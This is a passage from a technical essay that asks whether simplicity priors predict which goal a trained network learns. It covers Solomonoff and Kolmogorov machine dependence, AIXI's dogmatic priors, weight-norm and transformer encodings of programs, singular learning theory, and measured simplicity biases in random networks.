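Data that separate the goals can quickly overturn odds as long as these. One separating maze is enough if the reward in it is certain. If the evidence is noisy, and each separating maze is ten times as probable when A is the rewarded goal, twelve mazes bring the odds nearly level and the thirteenth puts A ahead. The defence is therefore right about stubborn priors, but it assumes that informative data will eventually arrive.

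The agreement theorem concerns all future events, but it does not guarantee that two learners will agree about mazes unlike those in training. Suppose one learner uses U and another uses V, and both receive a long record of mazes with the cheese in the corner, along with the rewarded moves. Both become almost certain that the next maze will also have the cheese in the corner, so they agree almost completely about the future. They can still give opposite answers about where a mouse should go when the cheese is in the middle, because both consider that case so improbable that their disagreement about it hardly affects the overall measure of agreement.

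The theorem also implies only that any two machines will come close to agreement given enough data, not that some fixed amount is enough for every pair. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that Solomonoff priors can take any shape on sequences of a fixed length, so some machines will still disagree after any given amount of data.

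### How far apart reasonable machines are

Kolmogorov knew that the choice of machine was arbitrary, but he suggested that reasonable choices would give complexity estimates that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. On that view, the complexity of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes, since the text takes millions of bits.

Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, trace later attempts to make the constants smaller. Leonid Levin pointed out in the 1970s that complexity often appears in an exponent, where a constant of only a few tens of bits is tolerable. He proposed a specific machine that he hoped would keep the constants that small, but apparently nobody used it afterwards. John Tromp built a compact language in which a universal program takes 425 bits, yet a basic theorem about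 the complexity of pairs still needed a constant of 1,876. For ordinary programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues guess from the size of old interpreters that the constants run from 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

A prior puts complexity in the place Levin worried about, where a shift of 100 bits multiplies the odds between two goals by about 10³⁰. Even if Kolmogorov was right about reasonable machines, the differences he allowed between them are much larger than A's 20-bit advantage, so a change of machine could reverse it. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" are probably at least as close in length as A and B.

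Stricter requirements on the machine do not obviously help. Some textbooks require a machine that can run every other machine through a prefix, as in the proof above. Others require only that its description lengths be within a constant of the shortest possible. Bauwens and colleagues prove that both requirements allow the same measures of basic Kolmogorov complexity. Given a machine that meets only the looser requirement, they find a block of programs that all start with a long run of zeros, none of which is a shortest program for anything. They can install a universal machine in that block without changing any complexity.

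They also show how to make chosen constants small. If a mathematician wants the result of some operation to be hardly more complex than its input, they can define a new machine that reserves a short code for that operation and runs everything else as before. The same method produced V, but here it has a legitimate use, and people with different purposes can have good reasons to choose different machines.

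Kolmogorov's defenders can reply that these constants are worst cases. A 50,000-bit interpreter sets an upper limit on how much description lengths can differ between two languages, and both languages may still rank a particular pair of goals the same way. If both have equally short words for "cheese" and "corner", the interpreter's length cancels out of the comparison. The theorem doesn't guarantee the ranking, so anyone relying on it has to compare the two goals on the machines in question.

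### Averaging over all machines

Müller tried to remove the arbitrariness by assigning probabilities to the machines. He reasoned that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. V can imitate U with a single extra bit, but U needs a long program to imitate V, because the program must contain a description of B.

To turn this into probabilities, he fed random bits to a universal machine one at a time. After the first bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so each bit in effect moves it from one machine to the next. If this random walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares could serve as weights for an average prior.

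If U and V were the only machines, the method would work well. Suppose U turns into V with probability 2⁻⁶⁰ at each step, and V turns into U with probability 1/2. The walk then spends only about 2⁻⁵⁹ of its time at V. V gives B a probability of about 1/2, so it adds about 2⁻⁶⁰ to B's average probability, the same as U does. B's average is therefore about 2⁻⁵⁹, while A's stays at about 2⁻⁴⁰. A is still favoured by 2¹⁹ to 1, so the rigged machine has only halved its advantage.

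When all universal machines are included, the walk has no stationary distribution, meaning no stable long-run share of time at each machine. Müller showed this by constructing an endless series of machines M₁, M₂, and so on. After reading i random bits, machine Mᵢ turns into the next machine in the series unless every bit was zero, in which case it turns into an ordinary universal machine. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂, and keeps halving. Multiplying the chances of staying shows that a walk starting at M₁ has about a 29 percent chance of moving along the series forever and never returning.

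Müller also gave a more general reason for the failure. A machine U* can be built that runs the same programs as U but swaps the names A and B in the output. On U*, A takes 60 bits and B takes 40. Each machine can imitate the other by swapping the names, so neither is harder to imitate. Any weighting that depends only on how easily machines imitate one another must therefore give U and U* equal weight, and averaging over them gives A and B equal probability. If all possible renamings are included, every output has the same probability as infinitely many others, which is possible only if they all have probability zero. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constants will fail for this reason.

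He did find infinite families of machines on which the walk settles down, and averaging over such a family removes some peculiarities of individual machines. But renaming all the outputs of any such family gives another family on which the walk settles down, so someone still has to choose between them.

Renaming matters less for a learner that already exists. Someone who wants to predict what one network will learn can examine its wiring, as with the two encodings of the toy network in the previous section, and doesn't need to average over all possible machines. This makes the problem tractable, but it means giving up on a measure of simplicity that is independent of the learner.

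### Bad priors for agents

The error bound applies to a learner that only predicts. An agent also affects which data it gets, and no invariance theorem is known for agents. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, has a Solomonoff-type prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of machine can permanently ruin its performance.

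Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. It can be built around any computable policy, such as "always turn left", with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The prior gives one environment a hundred times as much weight as the ordinary mixture of all environments. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the first deviation. If the agent deviates, it expects at most 1/101 of the maximum reward, since it can get any only if it isn't in that environment. So it keeps turning left as long as it expects more than 1/100 of the maximum from doing so.

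The agent never corrects its belief, because both hypotheses predict the same observations as long as it turns left. The weight of the punishing environment therefore stays at 100/101. Yet the machine behind this prior is close to a normal one by the usual measure, since it can run the normal machine with only seven extra bits.

This can make AIXI worse than chance at a simple task. Suppose it earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI will follow that policy and be right a third of the time, while coin tosses would be right half the time. If AIXI maximizes only its next reward, the threat doesn't change its choices and it predicts well. Leike and Hutter also show that a popular mathematical measure of an agent's intelligence depends so heavily on the machine that, for some machines, doing nothing scores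 close to the maximum.

Their remedy is exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. With the weights above, the agent would ignore the punishing environment about once in every hundred picks. It would then turn right, receive a reward, and rule out the punishing environment. But Leike and Hutter's exploring agent, which eventually does well on average whatever the machine, has to take actions that by its own estimates are probably very harmful or dangerous.

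AIXI's reward is fixed from outside, so these results don't show which goal a trained network will acquire. But the same mechanism protects a goal that is consistent with training, because the observations that would count against it are missing. Exploration works because it supplies those observations, just as mazes with the cheese in other places do for a network in training.

### Convergence or computability

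No program can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly, because that would require finding the shortest program for any given output, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever finish. The prior's defenders reply that learners can approximate it, for instance by searching for short programs and stopping after a fixed time. Neth argues that this reply undermines the appeal to convergence.

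The argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable method that assigns a probability to the next bit, there is a program that runs the method and always outputs the bit to which the method gave the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The method never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the infinite sequence probability zero, even though a short program produces it. Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable sequence.

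Different computable priors can rule out different sequences, so they aren't guaranteed to agree in the long run. A prior that treats all sequences as equally probable gives the endless sequence 0000… probability zero because, as the emerald example showed, it never learns from observations. Another computable prior can assign that sequence probability one from the start. These two will disagree forever on the same data. We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that would be a substantive assumption about the world, which Solomonoff designed his prior to avoid.

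Neth doubts that a physical system can have an incomputable prior, since it can only act on what it computes. This counts against the objection that the incomputable prior represents what a learner really believes and the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. The objection certainly fails for a neural network of fixed size, trained for a fixed time. Such a network is a computable learner, so even the long-run guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it.

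### Whether the prior favours simplicity

Sterkenburg questions whether Solomonoff's prior has much to do with simplicity. His 2016 paper on Solomonoff prediction and Occam's razor uses a theorem that the priors resulting from all possible universal machines can also be defined as mixtures. Each mixture combines all the predictors that a program can approximate from below, with any positive weights that a program can approximate in the same way. Program length doesn't appear in this second definition. Sterkenburg concludes that the prior's real assumption is that some effective procedure generates the data, and that the prior cannot justify a preference for simple hypotheses without already assuming that preference.

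A lemma of Leike and Hutter shows that we can reduce any of these mixtures to a thousandth of its weight, give the other 999 thousandths to any one computable hypothesis, and still have a universal mixture. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly point out that any prior becomes a preference for simplicity if we define the length of each hypothesis as the logarithm of one over its probability. The claim that networks prefer simple goals is therefore empty unless someone fixes the measure of simplicity without looking at which goals networks prefer.

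Advocates can answer that computability is a weak assumption about the world and that much follows from it, including the error bound. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, still maintains that no prior is universal in the required sense, and questions whether Solomonoff's method is an ideal for machine learning.

In a 2020 paper on Occam's razor, Daniel Herrmann criticizes a different argument for simplicity, one from learning theory. Suppose a hypothesis is wrong on more than a tenth of cases. The chance that it fits 100 randomly chosen examples is less than 0.9¹⁰⁰. Given 361 hypotheses, the chance that at least one this bad fits all 100 examples is less than 361 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 percent. According to the argument, since there are few short hypotheses, a short one that fits the data is probably close to the truth. Herrmann objects that the calculation uses the number of hypotheses,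 not their length, and proves a similar theorem that would favour complex hypotheses if read the same way.

An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows what Herrmann means. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, using arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 18. We have seen that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule f(x) = x fits and predicts that 0 goes to 0, but the rule x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits and predicts that 0 goes to 9. The first rule belongs to a family of 361 straight-line rules and the second to a family of 361 cubic rules that all begin x³ − 4x², so the guarantee is the same for both.

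The obvious reply is that nobody would have picked that cubic family without looking at the answers. This is a good reason to distrust it, but the reason depends on what the person choosing could have thought of beforehand rather than on the rule itself. The guarantee also covers only new examples from the same source as the old ones, so it gives no reason to prefer one of two goals that differ only out of distribution.

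### Natural machines and information already held

Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter considered in 2011 whether some universal machines are more natural than others, in a long philosophical defence of Solomonoff's method. Neth calls the discussion inconclusive. Hutter had earlier suggested that a natural machine should need only a short interpreter to run on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter consider also requiring the reverse, that the reference machine should need only a short interpreter to run on the new one. V fails the test if U is the reference, because its interpreter on U takes at least 59 bits, and U fails for the same reason if V is the reference. The result therefore depends on the choice of reference machine.

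Choosing the machine with the best track record doesn't avoid the problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that learning which bias to use is itself a learning problem of the same kind. However many problems have been solved, the possible continuations divide equally among the possible answers to the next one, so any preference for one answer must come from something other than the record.

They propose giving up the search for an absolute measure and counting program length relative to information the learner already has, which they call its vantage point. Formally, they give the universal machine access to an extra tape q, which can hold programs, data or whole languages. The shortest program for x can now look things up on q. To specify *Hamlet*, one could type out the whole play, but a reader with a copy needs only the title. Similarly, if a better programming language exists, q can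 contain its interpreter, and a program needs to include only the address where the interpreter is stored.

They then prove a bound on how much better any rival could do. Let the loss on a sequence x be the logarithm of one over the probability that a predictor gave it. For every rival predictor with code p,

loss of Solomonoff prediction with q − loss of p ≤ information that p contains about x beyond q, plus a constant.

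The constant depends only on the underlying machine. A rival can therefore do much better than q only if its code already contains information about the data that q lacks, such as next year's sports results. There is also a proof that no short program can create such information. This argument is a better defence than an appeal to natural machines, because it explains why a learner that uses all the information it has had no good reason to choose differently.

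Like the earlier bounds, this one can't determine which goal a learner has, because it measures loss only on data that arrive. If two goals agree on every item in x, a learner can have a low loss on x and still pursue either of them afterwards. Ebtekar and colleagues also assume unlimited computing time, so anything a short program could eventually compute counts as easy to reach. They remark that with infinite computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer. A real network has a fixed number of layers, so it can't use a goal that takes a thousand years to derive from a short description.

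Their proposal changes how we should regard the rigged machine. V gives B a one-bit code, which looks absurd if V is supposed to be an impartial measure of simplicity. But it may be realistic as a description of a particular learner, because V behaves like U with a library in which B is the first entry. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the tape would hold common computing operations for an untrained network, and could hold the training data or the weights for a pretrained one. A language model trained on a lot of text about a goal may need only a small adjustment to pursue it, even if an untrained network of the same design would need a long description. For such a model, the code lengths depend on both its architecture and its earlier training.

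## Theorems that treat a neural network as a programming language

We can think of an architecture as a machine, its weights as a program, and the function the network computes as the program's output. If this comparison holds, the architecture supplies the universal machine, so nobody has to decide which one is natural. An ordinary network isn't quite universal, because its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can perform. But theorists have proved several results that link what is simple for a network to K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes a function f.

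### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

One such result concerns the prior over functions, P(f), which is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f. Researchers usually write it as

P(f) ≤ 2^−(aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, every extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that f can have.

The bound comes from Leonid Levin's coding theorem, which equates Solomonoff's prior with 2^−K up to a constant factor. Half of this carries over to any distribution that a program can compute. Suppose k bits are enough to describe an architecture and the way its weights are drawn. A computer with this description can work out P(f) for every function and give the more probable functions shorter codewords, of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits each. The description and the codeword together specify f, so

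K(f) ≤ k + log₂(1/P(f)) + c

for some constant c. Rearranging gives the bound, with a = 1 and b = −(k + c). Other values of a appear when researchers replace K, which no program can compute, with a practical estimate on a different scale.

A few lines of code can describe a network with billions of random weights, because the code only has to draw the weights rather than list them. So k is tiny compared with the complexity of a table of a million random labels, and the bound implies that a random network will almost never compute that table. But the bound may be uninformative for small functions. A function of seven on/off inputs has 128 possible input combinations, so 128 bits are enough to list its outputs. If k + c is 1,000, the upper limit on the probability of each such function is above 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any of them.

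The bound also sets no minimum on a function's probability. A network that computed each of the 2¹²⁸ functions of seven inputs with equal probability would satisfy it, since none of them needs a program much longer than 128 bits, but simple functions would be no more likely than complex ones. So if "go to the cheese" has a short program, its prior probability can be high, but it doesn't have to be.

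### Whether the bound is trivial

In *Simplicity arguments*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suspects that the bound tells us very little, because the proof works for any distribution over weights. As Ebtekar and colleagues observed of priors in general, anyone can make probable functions count as simple by giving them short codes. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity". For example, if any of a thousand townspeople could be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because more suspects fit it.

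We can partly answer the objection by fixing the machine that defines K before choosing the network. The length of the distribution's description then enters the bound through k. Someone could design a network to compute a particular table of a million random labels, but describing that network would take about a million bits. So the bound is informative when the architecture is much easier to describe than the functions in question. If two goals differ by 20 bits and the architecture takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is almost uninformative and Carlsmith's objection still holds.

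A stronger answer comes from experiments. Carlsmith notes that experimenters have used Lempel–Ziv complexity, a practical measure based on how much a computer can compress a string by using its repetitions. This measure doesn't depend on the network, and functions that were simple by it had higher prior probability. The result is informative because the network with equal probabilities would have failed the same test. But it applies to the networks in those experiments, and Levin's theorem alone doesn't imply it.

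### Programs stored in a transformer

A different approach is to choose a prior over weights so that it matches Kolmogorov complexity. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, did this for transformers, using the idea that learning is a form of compression. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a list of inputs X, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels Y in as few bits as possible. With a two-part code, she first sends a hypothesis h, such as a setting of a network's weights, and then sends the labels in a code based on that network's predictions. The total length is

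−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h),

where α is a prior that they agreed on beforehand. Only the first term can separate hypotheses that predict the labels equally well.

Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code universal if, for every dataset, its shortest message is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. This requires hypotheses that cover every computable function, and a prior under which each such function f can be specified in about K(f) bits, where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f.

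To build such a code from transformers, they used ALTA, a compiler that turns hand-written programs into transformer weights. They put a row of extra tokens in front of the input and stored a program z in the numbers attached to those tokens. The other weights make the layers act as an interpreter that emulates a Turing machine running z on the input. More layers allow more steps of computation, and more tokens allow a longer program. The design resembles the proof of the invariance theorem, where an interpreter is followed by a program. They chose a prior that gives probability 2^−|z| to the weights containing z, and zero to all weights not built this way.

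They call the result "asymptotically optimal". This means that as the numbers of layers and tokens grow without limit, the length of Alice's shortest message comes within a constant of the best any two-part code can achieve. For a transformer of fixed size, the guarantee is weaker and covers only programs that finish within the time and space available. The researchers chose the prior themselves, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary random weights favour short programs.

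The penalty for a program can depend on where the network stores it. Shaw and colleagues considered storing the program in the network's internal layers instead of the extra tokens. The number of weights then grows with the square of the program's length, and so does their upper bound on the penalty. If actual penalties followed that bound, goals of 40 and 60 bits would have penalties proportional to 1,600 and 3,600, a much larger gap. But a more efficient encoding might avoid the increase.

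They also tested whether training could find a simple solution to parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Gradient descent can't work with a prior that is zero almost everywhere, so they used one under which weights have shorter descriptions if they cluster around a few values. They proved that this version is also asymptotically optimal. They then trained transformers from random weights and compared them with one that started from a solution they had compiled by hand.

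| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Not applicable | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Short description | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled by hand | Short description | 870 | 100% | 100% |

All three networks fit the training strings perfectly, but only the hand-compiled one kept working on longer strings. That solution scored much better on the objective, yet the optimizer stopped at one that took about 3,000 times as many bits. In a smaller experiment, a two-layer network only had to copy its input, and training again failed to find the solution that took fewer bits. The learned prior had merged into a single peak, but that solution needed several narrow ones.

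So even if we knew which goal consistent with training was simplest for an architecture, we couldn't be sure that training would find it. Here, researchers wrote a preference for simplicity directly into the objective and still didn't get the simple rule, although parity is notoriously hard for transformers and a better optimizer might succeed.

### Small weights and short programs

Most developers don't use a specially built prior, but many use weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that this penalty is also related to program length. The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and gain one position of memory each time. This makes them universal. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and lies between fixed limits.

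Let ‖θ‖ₚᵖ be the sum of the sizes of a network's weights, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 it is the sum of squares, the usual target of weight decay. Musat proves that, among all the networks that compute f, the smallest value satisfies

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

The proof translates between networks and programs. Suppose a network has N non-zero weights. A program can list them using about log₂ N bits for each one's position and a few more for its value, so K(f) is at most about N log₂ N. Every non-zero weight adds at least δᵖ to the norm, so a network with a small norm has a fairly short program.

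For the other direction, Musat encodes a program of n bits in the positions of the non-zero weights in a large grid, where each weight is either 0 or δ. The grid has so many positions that each non-zero weight can encode nearly log₂ n bits, so about n / log₂ n of them are enough when n is large. The network reads the grid one cell at a time, copies the program into its memory, and runs it on an emulated universal machine.

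A ratio that approaches 1 doesn't tell us which of two goals has the smaller norm. Suppose the shortest programs for two policies, one pursuing each goal, take 1,000,000 and 1,000,020 bits. For both, K / log₂ K is about 50,000, and the values differ by less than one unit. If the true minimum norm differed from this estimate by 1 percent, the error would be 500 units, easily enough to reverse the order. The error could be much larger, because the ratio may approach 1 very slowly. With the grid size in Musat's proof, a million-bit program needs about 375,000 non-zero weights. A network with fewer may exist, but the theorem doesn't establish how many fewer for a program of this length. The invariance theorem keeps the difference between two measures below a constant, but here the difference may keep growing.

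Musat also says that the result covers only global optima, meaning the best weights that exist, and not the dynamics of training. The result doesn't carry over easily to random weights either. Suppose all the weights in a network are drawn independently from one distribution, which may depend on the network's size. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit as the network gets larger, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. If that number stays bounded, almost none of the networks ever produce any output. Musat leaves open whether distributions of the first kind might still favour short programs in some other way.

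Turning the norm directly into a prior doesn't work either, because the probabilities would sum to infinity. There are roughly 2^K functions with complexity near K, but a penalty exponential in the norm would shrink each function's probability only by a factor like 2^(−K / log₂ K).

### The learning coefficient

A description length or a minimum norm describes one setting of the weights. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, deals with all the settings near a solution. Suppose a network has two weights, each between −1 and 1, and its error is w₁² + w₂². The settings with an error below t form a disc of area πt. If the second weight makes no difference, so that the error is just w₁², these settings form a strip of area 4√t. When t is 0.0001, the disc covers about 0.008 percent of all settings and the strip covers 1 percent.

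As t shrinks, these areas shrink in proportion to t^λ, with λ = 1 for the disc and λ = 1/2 for the strip. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. A solution with a lower λ counts as simpler because more of weight space lies near it. In a model where every weight matters separately, λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks it can be much lower, since many changes to the weights have no effect or cancel out.

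Watanabe's free-energy formula shows how λ affects a Bayesian learner. The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to n training examples, averaged over the prior on weights. Under some technical conditions,

Fₙ = nLₙ + λ log n + smaller terms,

where Lₙ is the average loss per example at the best weights. We can apply the same formula to the region around each solution, and the region with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability. If two solutions fit equally well, the odds between their regions are roughly n^(λ₂ − λ₁) in favour of the first. With λ₁ = 5, λ₂ = 7 and 1,000 examples, that is a million to one, ignoring the smaller terms.

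These odds grow with n, even though more data can't change the odds between goals that fit the data equally well. Both results hold because each region also contains weights that fit slightly worse than the solution at its centre. More examples rule these out, and a region with a lower λ loses a smaller share of its weights. So λ is relevant to which goal a network learns only if most of the weights near a solution give the network the same goal as the solution.

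Under the formula, a slightly worse solution can also be more probable when n is small enough. Suppose its loss is 0.01 higher per example but its λ is lower by 3. The higher loss counts against it by 0.01n, and the lower λ counts in its favor by 3 log n, so it is more probable until n reaches about 2,300.

### Programs that behave alike but differ inside

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) applies this theory to Turing machines. Programs are normally discrete strings of symbols. The paper places them in a continuous space of noisy programs by letting a universal machine misread each entry of the code with some probability. A program's learning coefficient then reflects how much small reading errors affect its output.

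Two programs can give the same outputs and still have different learning coefficients (λ), because errors spread through them differently. If a program corrects its own errors, a single misreading may have no effect on the output, and Murfet and Troiani show that this can lower the upper bound on λ. Program length doesn't capture this kind of simplicity, so a Bayesian learner could prefer a program for being robust as well as for being short.

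One of their examples is a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. They tested it on six strings of one or two letters, running it for two steps on each. Its code can vary in 30 independent directions, but only four affect the error to second order. In 24 of the others, misreadings make no difference at this order, and in the remaining two, the effects of different misreadings cancel.

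The comparison requires two machines to agree only on the inputs that occur in the data. If the cheese were always in the corner, a cheese-seeking program and a corner-seeking program would both qualify, so we could in principle use λ to predict which goal a Bayesian learner favours. When there are finitely many possible inputs, λ can depend on which ones occur in the data but not on how often. A larger variety of mazes might therefore change the preferred goal, even if the cheese were in the corner in all of them. This is a theoretical reason to doubt that an architecture favours the same goal on every dataset consistent with both.

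The geometry also depends on the choice of universal machine. Murfet and Troiani describe a machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the answer instead of running that part, so the part's internal structure no longer affects the geometry. They think it is probably unreasonable to expect one correct geometry for each program, and they know of no counterpart to the invariance theorem that would limit how much the geometry differs between machines. They also warn that the smaller terms in the free-energy formula may matter for programs.

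Troiani and Murfet connect λ with Solomonoff's prior in a second paper, *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026). They construct a machine that imitates a Bayesian learner. The machine uses random bits to pick a region of weight space, then a smaller region inside that one, and so on. At each step it generates the next item of data from the weights at the centre of the current region. The regions shrink so quickly that the error in the log-probability at step t is at most 1/t². The errors add up to at most π²/6, so the machine's probability of producing any given data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian learner's.

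Since this machine is one of the programs that contribute to Solomonoff's prior M, its probability gives a lower limit for M. For data xₙ consisting of n items,

−log M(xₙ) ≤ nLₙ + λ log n + a constant,

provided that the data and the model meet certain conditions. The constant pays for describing the model, including its architecture, and λ determines how the rest of the bound grows with the data. But the inequality runs in only one direction. A completely different program might predict the data with far fewer bits, so the result doesn't show that solutions with a low λ have short programs.

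### Deep learning as a search for programs

Some researchers go further and suggest that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that fits the data. On this hypothesis, training tends to find simple algorithms made of reusable parts. It would do so without trying programs one by one, the step that makes Solomonoff's method infeasible.

The best evidence comes from looking inside trained networks. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by 113. It first memorized the sums in its training data and failed on all others. After much more training, it suddenly got the others right too. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights that it was placing the numbers around a circle and adding them as angles. Memorization and the circular algorithm both fit the training data, and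 weight decay appears to have caused the switch from one to the other. Researchers have also found image networks that detect a dog's head by combining detectors for its eyes, snout and fur.

Supporters of the hypothesis admit that such clear examples are rare and that two large gaps remain. One is that nobody has defined which program a given set of weights contains. The input–output function isn't enough to identify the program, because a lookup table and an algorithm can compute the same function. Dividing weight space into a separate region for each program may not work either, because a network can change smoothly from one program to another with no natural boundary between them.

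The other gap is in explaining how training finds short programs. Known general methods for finding them take exponential time or worse, and gradient descent uses only local information about the error. Supporters suspect that similar programs lie along easy paths in weight space, so that training can build complex programs from simpler ones, but they have no proof. Watanabe's formula doesn't fill this gap, because it describes a Bayesian learner rather than gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent and random drawing agree closely, which makes it more plausible that a Bayesian learner can stand in for gradient descent, at least for ordinary test items. But Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment shows that the search can fail.

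### When architectures agree, and by how much

Measures of simplicity can differ by more than a constant between architectures that aren't universal. Musat cites two proofs from 2025 about networks without loops. In one, Jacot related the size of a circuit of logic gates to the weight norm of residual networks, whose layers add corrections to their input. In the other, Mingard and colleagues studied two-layer networks whose weights can take only three values, where the relevant measure is the length of a formula that lists combinations of inputs joined by "or".

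These measures differ greatly on parity. A program for parity takes one line, however long the input is. A circuit for 20 inputs needs a few dozen gates. A formula of the third kind needs 524,288 combinations for those 20 inputs, one for every input with an odd number of 1s, and the number doubles with each extra input. If two rules fit the training data and one depends on parity, a looped network and a two-layer network could differ greatly in how likely they are to learn that rule over the other. The invariance theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to universal machines.

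For architectures that become universal as they grow, such as Shaw and colleagues' transformers, theorists can prove that the length of a goal's encoding matches K up to a constant, but they haven't measured the constant for the networks that developers train. Suppose an architecture's encoding of every goal is within 100 bits of K. If one goal's K is 20 bits lower than its rival's, its encoding could be anywhere from 220 bits shorter to 180 bits longer. A margin of 100 bits is reasonable, since the hand-compiled parity solution took 870 bits. The theorems therefore allow an architecture to reverse the order of two goals as close as "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", but they don't predict which goal a given network will learn.

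## Measured preferences of networks for simple functions

Theorems do not establish how strongly an ordinary network favours simple functions. Researchers can measure this for a very small network by drawing random weights millions of times and counting how often each function appears.

### Counting functions in random networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis used a network with seven inputs and one output, all either 0 or 1. It had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and otherwise output zero. The network's outputs for the 128 input combinations, written in a fixed order, form a string that completely describes its function. For a network with two inputs and the order 00, 01, 10, 11, the string 0110 would describe the function that outputs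 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

There are 2¹²⁸ possible Boolean functions of seven inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can produce almost all of them. Some functions came up repeatedly in the study's samples. If all functions were equally likely, even the largest sample, ten billion draws, would almost certainly never give the same one twice. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the one at rank r had a probability close to 1/(88.7r). On that curve, the most common function accounts for about 1 percent of draws and the hundredth for about 0.01 percent. If the curve continues to the end of the list, which no sample could confirm, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

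All the high-probability functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, meaning that their strings compress well. Whether the weights were drawn from a bell curve or a flat distribution made little difference. More probable functions also tended to be simpler by other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, although these measures agree only roughly with one another.

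Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved part of this for a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. A perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, has four possible input combinations. If both weights are positive, it outputs 1 for three of them, and if both are negative, it outputs 1 for none. If the weights differ in sign and size, it outputs 1 for two combinations when the larger weight is the positive one, and for one combination when the smaller weight is. Random signs make these four cases equally likely, so each count from 0 to 3 has a probability of 1/4.

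With seven inputs, by the same reasoning, each count from 0 to 127 has a probability of 1/128. Only one function never outputs 1, so it gets the whole 1/128. A perceptron can compute seven functions that output 1 exactly once, and they get 1/896 each on average. Far more functions output 1 for half of the input combinations, and they share another 1/128. This is a bias towards lopsided functions, which give nearly the same answer every time and have short formulas. The seven most common evenly balanced functions in the sample were those that copy one input and ignore the rest.

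The theorem depends on the input encoding. If the inputs are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, reversing every input reverses the sign of the sum, so a perceptron outputs 1 for exactly half of the combinations. Constant functions, which were the most probable with 0 and 1, are then impossible. The toy network for the mouse, with its cheese and corner inputs, is a perceptron of this kind. When Mingard and colleagues added more layers, the difference between the two encodings soon faded.

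Extra layers also made the bias stronger. For infinitely wide ReLU networks, they proved that adding layers makes the average function more lopsided, and in their samples from very deep networks, the two constant functions had nearly all the probability. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink (2026) proves a similar result for another layered system. As depth increases, the distribution of outputs first approaches algorithmic probability (Solomonoff's prior), then concentrates on the constants "true" and "false". Depth is part of the architecture, so adjusting it is one way a designer can change the prior without changing the data.

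Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues applied the approach to transformers and to LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time. They measured sensitivity, which is how readily the output changes when one input changes. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reports that sensitivity correlated well with other measures of complexity in both types of network. Functions from random networks were also much less sensitive than functions picked at random. The preference for simplicity therefore isn't limited to plain layered networks, but these results don't show whether two architectures prefer the same simple function.

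### Changing the bias while keeping the data

A network that favours simple functions might generalize well for some other reason. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the bias towards simple functions and keep everything else the same. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the 2025 journal version of the same work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this by replacing ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1, and varying the typical size of the starting weights, σ_w.

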